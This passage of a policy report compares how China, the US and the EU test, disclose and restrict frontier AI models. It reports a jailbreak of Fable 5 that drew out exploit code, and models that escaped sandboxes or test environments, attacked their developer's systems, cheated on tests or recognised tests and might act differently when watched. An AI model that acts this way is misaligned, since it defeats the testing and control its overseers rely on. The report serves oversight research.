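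The company's ethics committee makes the decision. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, law and products, and can invite outside experts. Many members therefore work for the company that wants to release the model. 刘 doubts that such promises will always hold when safety and commercial interests conflict.

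Because the tiers are relative, a model can also change tier without being modified. Suppose the strongest open-weight model completes 30% of the tasks in a hacking test and the frontier model completes 60%. A DeepSeek model that completes 45% is in L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that completes 50%, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. DeepSeek has a reasonable argument for this, since a criminal could download the rival's model instead. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one easier to justify. DeepSeek says it will record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one, which may limit the problem.

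The four risks are close to the four that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess, and "systemic risk" is the EU's term. DeepSeek had not signed the Code as of January 2026, but it may have written the policy partly with EU regulators in mind.

MiniMax made a similar decision about M4, a model it launched the same week. The company says M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, lists MiniMax's findings from tests and training. The company says M4 broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software, and escaped from a sandbox. M4 also attacked MiniMax's own systems, according to the company, which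 strengthened them in response.

MiniMax then restricted the release in two ways. TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026) reports that the public version has weaker hacking abilities and that only approved security research institutions will get a separate "Cyber" edition. MiniMax also opened the hosted service first and held back the weights until it and outside testers had finished their safety evaluations, which it hoped would take weeks. This order makes sense because MiniMax can switch off a hosted service. How the company weakened the public version will matter a great deal, because users of the weights could immediately remove a filter outside the model and might be able to restore an ability that MiniMax had only trained the model not to use.

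Ma adds that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reportedly introduced their own restrictions. No law required DeepSeek or MiniMax to adopt these policies, and either company could later relax them.

### China's planned AI law

The government may eventually make some of these practices mandatory. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, said the government would speed up AI legislation and create safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. 凤凰AI研究院's *美媒：中国正在给狂奔的人工智能装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. Wang also promised transition periods, guidance to reduce the cost of compliance, and regulatory sandboxes for particular industries.

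These plans are not in force. Registration does not cover models that a company never offers to the public, but standards for the "whole life" of a system could. Wang's reported remarks include no pass mark for tests of dangerous abilities and no licence requirement for frontier models, and the promised concessions suggest that any new duties will be light at first.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

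The United States has no federal licence for AI models, but ten days after the executive order of 2 June 2026, the Commerce Department used other means to require licences for two models.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to check anyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

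The order came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, not after a failed government test. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the jailbreak. Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic. The US government and UK AISI had helped test the safeguards before release, but this did not protect Anthropic from a later order.

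Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that, in the company's own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws and every model tried, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others also had doubts about the threat. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives called it overstated in an open letter. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic gave no details of its concern. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the jailbreak exposed a gap in the safeguards but did not show that the gap made anyone more dangerous.

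### Whether using a chatbot counts as an export

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lawfare explains that these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would need. Commerce has often sent them to firms selling chips or chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

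The letter cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce applied the order to every foreign national and did not identify any such use. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

It is less clear whether a Fable 5 user, who types a prompt and reads the reply but never sees the model's weights or code, has received an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that regulators have traditionally taken an export to mean the transfer of something like source code, and have treated cloud computing as a service outside the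 rules.

Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called *distillation*. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Lawfare, however, considers the legal framework plausible at least on its face. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

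Members of Congress also wanted to know what evidence Commerce had used. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), a letter dated 18 June, contains twelve questions from two Democrats and two Republicans to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. They asked who had evaluated the model, whether other models had the same ability, and whether officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. A company facing a Chinese registration test or an EU investigation can find at least part of the equivalent answer in published rules.

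### How the order ended

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that officials were still debating how to release the models on 23 June. Reddie (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, on the grounds that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

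In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic specified that it would give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and provide staff and computing power for government testing. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter contains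 no criteria for reimposing the requirement and guarantees no hearing or appeal.

The June order had the advantage of speed. If a jailbreak gave anyone with an account a tool for attacking hospitals, officials would need to act within hours. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. The order did not meet those conditions.

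Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. They propose rating each one by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Amazon's technique would probably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. A common scale could give officials a better basis for acting, but the companies writing it stand to lose from strict rules.

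The US government reached a similar result with OpenAI without an export order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's models.

### State laws and bills in Congress

California and New York have the main US state laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessment. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

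SB 53 does not require a model to pass any test. A company can break the law by lying about a bad result or ignoring its own framework, but not simply by releasing a dangerous model. A company with a vague framework therefore has more freedom than one that has promised to stop at a specific level of risk.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

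Congress has not passed a comparable law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make companies take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing an advanced model. A company that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark and, like Representative Obernolte's bill on CAISI, remains a proposal.

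Federal attempts to override state AI laws have also fallen short. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on these laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to follow SB 53 unless a court or Congress sets it aside.

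### What the European Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require corrective measures under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101, in addition to demanding documents and evaluating models (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require the company to reduce a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. This condition does not apply to withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission could therefore try to make a company withdraw a model based on the company's own test results, though a court might expect more evidence for such a drastic step.

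The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

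Stan notes that refusing to answer an information request is enough for a fine. This includes the requests that the AI Office sent on 24 August, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The requests do not in themselves accuse anyone of breaking the law, but Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes them as the end of a very cooperative period.

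The Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on other companies' models. These channels could matter as much as the formal requests, because an employee may know about a bad test result that the company left out of its report.

### Reporting incidents

An accident or attack after testing can reveal a danger that the tests missed, but only if regulators hear about it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to 高. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

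The breach happened in July, just before the Commission could impose fines. Article 55 already required companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but OpenAI could dispute whether this applied to models in a test environment. The complaint is still a fair criticism of the system, because a regulator that depends on company blogs can't respond to incidents that companies don't disclose.

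| Rule | Main deadlines |
|---|---|
| **EU Code of Practice** | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| **California's SB 53** | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| **New York's RAISE Act (from 2027)** | 72 hours |
| **China's cybersecurity incident rules** | 4 hours for the more serious incidents on most operators' networks |

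China has the shortest reporting deadline, but its rules cover general cybersecurity incidents, so the victim of a break-in may have a clearer duty to report than the developer whose model caused it. California's SB 53 mostly covers incidents that cause death or injury, and some cases where a model deceives its own developer, so a break-in that exposed only data might not count. US federal law has no general duty to report AI incidents, although Anthropic has promised to tell the government about serious jailbreaks.

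### One model in three systems

Suppose a Chinese, an American and a European company each build the same model, using about 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train it. Its answers are polite and accurate, and it handles forbidden topics carefully. In the companies' own tests, it also finds previously unknown flaws in common server software and writes working attacks for a third of them. Each company wants to launch a public chatbot in its home market and publish the model's weights a month later.

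| Point | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the chatbot opens** | **Can stop it:** the CAC can refuse registration | **Uncertain:** no licence, but an export order is possible | **Company must hold back** if the risk is unacceptable; no official approval |
| **While the chatbot is running** | **Can stop it:** the CAC can suspend the service | **Uncertain:** an export order, as with Fable 5 | **Can stop it:** the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
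| **Before the weights are published** | **No specific rule** | **Uncertain:** an export order on firmer legal grounds | **Company must hold back** if the risk is unacceptable |
| **After the weights are published** | **Partly:** the CAC can stop public services built on them | **Unlikely** | **Partly:** the Commission can order a recall, but copies remain |

**In China**, the chatbot would probably pass, because it says very little that is objectionable. The CAC could still refuse it on national security grounds if officials learned of the hacking results. Chinese law also forbids supplying programs made specifically for breaking into networks, but that description hardly fits a general-purpose model. The company could then publish the weights without asking anyone. Under a policy like DeepSeek's, the model might fall into L3 and stay private, but a company without such a policy would not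 face that restriction.

**In the United States**, the company could volunteer for the classified review, but a bad result would not require it to delay release. California's SB 53 would not apply, because the model used only about an eighth of the computing power at which the law takes effect. To stop the chatbot, the Commerce Department would have to send another export letter and rely on the disputed argument that a conversation is an export.

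That argument is stronger for downloads of a model's weights. The weights are the technology itself, so sending them abroad looks much more like an ordinary export, as a footnote in Harvard Law Review suggests. But the rules exempt software that is already widely available, so the Commerce Department would have to act before the weights are published. The voluntary framework reportedly excludes open models from review, so officials would be less likely to hear of the danger in time.

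**In the European Union**, the model is above the compute threshold, so the company has to assess the hacking risk, using its own risk tiers if it has signed the Code. It might reasonably decide that filters and monitoring make the chatbot acceptable. Offering the model for download is harder to justify, because the company has to consider people who would remove the safeguards. A company that found the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway would break its commitments under the Code and could be fined for breaching Article 55.

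The company judges the result before the AI Office does. If the company's risk tiers are lenient, it can publish the model's weights before the AI Office has finished reading the report. The Commission could later order a recall, and the company and the websites hosting the files could take them down, but anyone who had already downloaded the model could keep using it to look for flaws.

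## What is published and how far the results can be trusted

Official test results for a named model are usually public only if the model is Chinese and the tester is American. CAISI publishes the names and scores of the Chinese models it assesses. China's internet regulator and the EU's AI Office do not publish companies' results, and CAICT usually leaves the models' names out of what it publishes.

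| Test | What outsiders can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **China's registration assessment** | Which services have registered | Scores, questions and the regulators' own findings |
| **CAICT's benchmark** | Averages, risk ratings and certificates | In most cases, which model got which result |
| **CAISI's assessments** | Named models, scores, margins of error and descriptions of the tests | Private questions and most pre-release tests of US models |
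| **US classified benchmark** | Its existence and general purpose | Tasks, threshold and results |
| **EU company evaluations** | Summaries, where the Code of Practice calls for them | The full reports to the AI Office |

### Secrecy in China and the EU

The CAC's list of registered services contains no scores, so a chatbot that barely reached the 90% pass mark looks the same as one that gave no bad answers.

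CAICT publishes more, but ChinAI found most of its results anonymised. Leaving out names probably helps CAICT recruit companies, since a bad score then does them little harm. This reason doesn't apply to the 2025 coding test, because CAICT chose open-source models, which it could test without the developers' consent. It rated two of the 15 models as high risk but didn't name them, so a business using one of the 15 couldn't tell whether its model was one of the two. Certificates also skew the public record towards good results, because a company can advertise a good result under its own name while the bad results stay anonymous.

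In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the documents that companies submit under Article 55, protecting trade secrets among other things. Signatories of the Code of Practice publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but inclusion on the list does not indicate how well the company tested the model.

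Outsiders therefore depend largely on what companies choose to release, such as the "system cards" that US developers publish with major models. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the card for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI ran the final safety tests on the version of the model it released. It concentrated on biology, with tests ranging from questions about the stages of creating a biological threat to troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI treated the model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. One of the question sets is unpublished, which protects it from leaking into training data but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

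Despite this fairly detailed disclosure, experts who reviewed company practices for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found important gaps in what developers published. They judged that companies paid too little attention to some major risks, didn't adequately check whether their test results would hold outside the test, and used external reviewers who weren't truly independent. They also found that company practices generally fell below the standard of the EU's Code.

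### What CAISI stopped publishing

*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News also said the centre had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

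CAISI's publications show that the halt was not total. In July it published assessments of GLM-5.2 and, with UK AISI, Kimi K3. The two institutes updated the Kimi K3 assessment on 12 August. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The newer entries are guidance, such as practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press may have been referring to the lack of new model assessments in the autumn, but its wording is too broad for the whole year.

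All three models assessed after the June report are Chinese. This is consistent with an instruction that covered only American models or made an exception for foreign ones. But the pattern began before the reported instruction. The earlier model reports that NIST lists under the centre's CAISI name, from September 2025 and spring 2026, were about DeepSeek. The most recent report on an American model is from December 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute and published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 with its UK counterpart.

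CAISI still publishes results for American models because it uses them for comparison. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on hacking and other tests. These scores show how capable the American models are, but the assessment doesn't discuss their particular weaknesses as it does GLM-5.2's.

CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 don't cover Chinese propaganda and censorship, although its DeepSeek report of September 2025 did. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". The Kimi K3 assessment was about hacking, so the omission there is unremarkable, but the GLM-5.2 assessment was much broader, and leaving the subject out looks more like a decision. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on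 the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the commerce secretary about the missing coverage in August. He also asked why CAISI had, according to press reports, removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

The public record shows that CAISI kept publishing technical guidance and hacking results for Chinese models but stopped reporting on political content. It does not establish whether the June instruction caused that change, or whether CAISI shelved reports it had been preparing on American models.

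Senator Budd's office gave two reasons for publishing as much as possible. Open findings help outside researchers build better tests, and reports on DeepSeek's security flaws help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. The second reason is sound, but if a country publishes mainly the faults of a rival's models, readers will get a distorted impression of its own models, even if every score is right.

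The administration has been more consistently secretive about the August testing framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about it and reached an agreement with the government in September. The government then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### A count of what Chinese companies disclose

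Companies' own disclosures could make up for some of this secrecy, but in China they are rare. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The count covers models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026.

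| Releases | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **All releases** | 857 | 100% |
| **No safety disclosure found** | 813 | 94.9% |
| **Safety result that matches the specific model** | 31 | 3.6% |
| **Matching result available at or before launch** | 9 | 1.1% |

The 13 releases missing from the table had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. The figure of nine matters most to anyone planning to use a new model. A result that appears months after release is little help to a company that has already built a product on the model, and it comes too late to influence the release of open weights.

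The count covers only published results. Any of these models used in a registered chatbot should have gone through the required assessment, but the company sends those results to the regulator, not to the public. Companies may also have run other private tests.

The large total also makes disclosure look rarer than it may be for the models that matter most. It averages about 95 releases per company, far more than the number of flagship models any of them has had, so many are presumably different sizes, updates or specialised versions. A developer that released a model in ten sizes and tested the largest thoroughly could score only 10% on this measure. The period also begins before ChatGPT existed, when few developers anywhere published safety results. A count of flagship models from 2026 alone would be a fairer guide to current practice and could give a much higher figure. But a variant can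 behave differently from the main model, so a result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. SemiAnalysis also counted only whether a result existed and did not assess the quality of the test.

SemiAnalysis did not count American or European releases, so its figures can't show that Western companies do better. American developers also release small models and minor updates, and a detailed card for GPT-5 doesn't show how often they publish safety results for those releases.

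Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) assesses Chinese and American companies on their policies and practices rather than counting releases. It calls Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. But according to CAISI, Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so the American government provided safety information about that model that the developer had not. The institute also criticizes American companies and urges Meta to make the risk thresholds in its framework measurable and have the framework audited. The 2025 edition credited Chinese companies with stronger basic accountability on some points, because Chinese law requires them to label AI content and report incidents.

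### Leaked answers

A published score is useful only if the test measured what it was supposed to. If a model has learned some of the answers in training, its score rises by an amount that is easy to estimate. Suppose the model has learned a share *c* of the questions and always gets those right, while it gets a share *p* of the others right. Its expected score is

c + (1 − c) × p

A model that gives acceptable answers to 87% of new questions should fail China's assessment. If it has learned a quarter of the question bank, its expected score rises to about 90.3% (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.87), which is a pass.

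CAISI uses private tests such as PortBench to guard against test material leaking into training data, but it did not use one for Kimi K3's overall hacking rating. UK AISI and CAISI based that rating on ExploitBench alone. Because ExploitBench is public, Kimi K3's training data may have included descriptions of some of the flaws in the test. On the simulated corporate network, Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. Both tests therefore rank Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2 at hacking, which offers some reassurance about the rating, but they can't establish the size of the gap.

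The EU's Code leaves most of the search for leaked test questions to the companies, which are better placed than any official to do it because they know what was in their training data. But they have less reason to look hard if a leak makes the model seem safer. In tests of hacking ability, they have more reason to look, since a leak makes the model seem more dangerous and could trigger extra safeguards.

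A model can also get answers during a test. In August 2026, outside testers found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment and reached the open internet, according to reports cited by Khanna. The researcher who reported this said the model lacked the guardrails to stop it from cheating. An escape is a security incident, and it also means testers can no longer be sure that the model solved a task by itself.

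### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. A model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, at least under those conditions, but one that fails may lack the ability or may have been given an unsuitable prompt or too little time. Reports that a model can do something dangerous therefore deserve more trust than reports that it can't, provided that the model didn't cheat.

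Practical limits restricted the Kimi K3 assessment. The evaluators ran only some of their hacking tests because of how they had to host the model. On the simulated network, they stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, which a model that writes long chains of reasoning may use up before it has done all it can. They also made only ten attempts, and one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The evaluators called the results preliminary, but a single success is enough to support the conclusion that the model can attack weakly defended networks. The claim that Kimi K3 is well behind the American models is also supported by its results on ExploitBench, where it was far behind.

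CAISI had more time with GLM-5.2, but it did not remove the model's built-in refusals, although a criminal could. Leaving them in place probably made little difference to the ExploitBench result, because GLM-5.2 showed no sign of refusing such tasks. It could matter more in other areas, such as biology, where the model does refuse some requests. A European company following the Code would have to go further than CAISI did, because the Code requires it to match the efforts of likely misusers.

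Even competent evaluators get different results from the same benchmark. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and token limits. It also warns that tests of Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services might give different results, especially for safeguards. CAISI's findings may therefore not apply to the system people use on Z.ai's website.

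China's assessment has the opposite problem because the company is looking for acceptable answers. It gains nothing by finding the prompt that produces the worst answer, and the standard doesn't require it to look for that prompt.

### Testers who depend on the tested

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* criticises the public's dependence on a private company "grading its own homework", and the fact that each leading laboratory makes the final decision on what it releases and when. It accepts that OpenAI's safeguards may be strong and doesn't argue that GPT-5.5 is dangerous, but objects that outsiders have no good way to find out.

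The same complaint applies to the tests that companies run in China and the EU, and CAISI and CAICT also need the companies' goodwill. A tester that depends on a company can do as much harm without changing a score, by choosing an easy test, describing a bad result mildly or not publishing it.

One way to judge a tester that is not independent is to look for findings that go against its interests. CAISI, which is supposed to promote American AI, credited the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with resisting public hijacking attacks. CAICT gave two Chinese models its worst rating even though it serves China's industry ministry. These findings suggest that both bodies take measurement seriously, but they are weaker evidence about results the two bodies have not published.

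Company test results should be read in a similar way. OpenAI's classification of GPT-5 as highly capable in biology is believable partly because it obliged the company to add safeguards. A company's claim that its model falls just short of a dangerous level needs more evidence, ideally from someone who wasn't paid to produce it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness threatens even a well-designed test by an independent evaluator. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, measured it in Chinese models with a version of an Anthropic test, which puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or its continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives the results, which Neo Research published in June 2026:

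| Model | Developer | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4.5 Opus** | Anthropic | Nearly 80% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | Moonshot AI | 60% |
| **GLM 5.1** | Z.ai | 39% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | DeepSeek | 17% |

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models had been close to zero only a few months earlier. Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, warned that developers' own tests might not reflect how a model behaves once people are using it.

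Claude's high score doesn't mean that it behaves badly in 80% of real conversations, or that its test results are 80% wrong. The percentages also come from only one type of test. A dramatic story in which someone plans to shut the model down may be much easier to recognise as fiction than a request to fix a program, so awareness of being tested could be far lower in ordinary tests.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional, but it did not consistently act on this. Neo Research attributed this to the model's weaker reasoning, so a later version might behave differently. A capability test is still useful when the model knows it is being tested, as long as the model tries its best. In hacking tests, the artificial setting seems to have done little to put models off. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both attempted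 ExploitBench tasks, which hardly resemble normal work, though either model could still have held something back.

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts the results more when the test measures behaviour. In China's assessment, a model that recognises an examiner's question could answer more cautiously than it would with a customer. This is probably a bigger problem for agents, which might follow rules during a test and break them in real use, than for blunt questions on forbidden topics, where the developer wants the model to be cautious with everyone. Evaluators also can't easily solve the problem by trusting models that show less awareness. The Next Web reports that more capable models have consistently shown more of it, so a model that shows little may just be less able to notice a test.

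The EU's Code tells companies to guard against sandbagging, but companies and officials share the difficulty of proving that a model wasn't pretending.

### Two outside checks

Concordia AI tests Chinese and foreign models for its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform without waiting for companies to sign up. In the first version, from 2025, Concordia gave each model a capability score and a safety score in four areas (hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control) and combined the scores into a risk index.

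Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

Such an index can rise because models have become more capable, even if their safeguards are no worse than before, so a severalfold rise doesn't mean that a disaster has become several times as likely. Some of the August increase might also come from changes to the tests in the new version. The May finding is more informative in one respect, because it separates two kinds of safety that a single index would blend. Concordia is more independent of companies than CAICT is, but it has worked with Shanghai AI Lab, which develops models, so it isn't fully independent of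 developers.

The other check is on how companies respond when someone else finds a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in these reports, the researchers classed 211 as adverse because they might indicate a safety hazard in an identifiable company's models, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

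For 154 of the 179, or 86%, no specific and proportionate public response from the company was found. A response counted only if the company documented a particular remedy, such as a new safeguard or a limit on access, and said it was responding to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one of these cases led to binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed quietly, fixed in their next model or were already working on when the outside report appeared. Companies also have reasons to keep security repairs vague, since details can help attackers. Still, the study shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company fixed a problem or ignored it. Anthropic responded to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 with a new classifier that it described publicly, which is the kind of response the researchers were looking for.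 But Anthropic was trying to get an export order lifted, an incentive that most companies don't have when outsiders report a problem.

The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up. China's registration procedure already includes a version of this, with rounds of review and correction, but these are private and mostly concern content. The AI Office could start by asking companies what they have done about published findings, which would take far fewer staff than running its own tests.

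### Whose weaknesses they are

Leaked answers, weak elicitation and evaluation awareness affect all three systems because they come from the models and the tests. A government can reduce these problems with private questions, more testing time and realistic tasks, but changing its legal powers will not remove them. All three systems also rely on the companies. This reliance is strongest in China and the EU, where companies produce most of the official evidence, while CAISI runs its own tests and needs the companies mainly for early access to closed models.

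China's particular weakness is that the public can't tell which model got which result. CAICT could fix much of this, without new powers or tests, by naming the open models whose scores it already has.

The weakness of the American system is that it publishes selectively. CAISI's reports are the most informative official ones, and they include methods and margins of error that let readers challenge the conclusions. But they mainly cover a rival's models, and the White House can reportedly block them with an unpublished instruction. Requiring CAISI to publish the same kind of report on every model once it is on sale would protect it from that pressure, although it would also make companies less willing to volunteer for testing.

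The EU lacks an independent result to compare with the companies' own. Confidential reports, like tax returns, can work well if the regulator checks them. Until the AI Office completes and publishes at least one evaluation of its own, outsiders can't know whether the companies' reports are accurate or whether the Office would notice if they weren't.

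## Testing other countries' models and sharing results

A government can download a foreign open-weight model and test it without asking the developer. US and British institutes have tested several Chinese models this way. China can't do the same with the most capable American models, because their developers keep the weights private. China and the United States have only begun to discuss how to share what they learn from testing.

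### Why one country's tests matter in another

Over the past year, Chinese open models accounted for 17.1% of downloads worldwide and American ones for 15.8%, according to research by MIT and Hugging Face cited by 凤凰AI研究院. China now has its own export controls on AI, but AI Safety in China wrote in October 2026 that the controls did not mean an end to open-weight releases.

A German hospital that installs a Chinese model can't rely on China's required assessment, because a pass would be very weak evidence that an attacker couldn't hijack the model.

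Tests of foreign models also give defenders some warning. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates how long models that anyone can download take to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. In July the institute put the delay at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Open models can also be much cheaper to run. One long attempt on a simulated corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far. V4 Pro occasionally refused a short hacking task, and the testers got around this by trying again.

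Chinese officials have the same worry about American models. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese testers can examine American open models and some public services, but Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations. They therefore have to rely largely on what Americans publish to assess the models that Chinese officials fear most.

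### The joint test of Kimi K3

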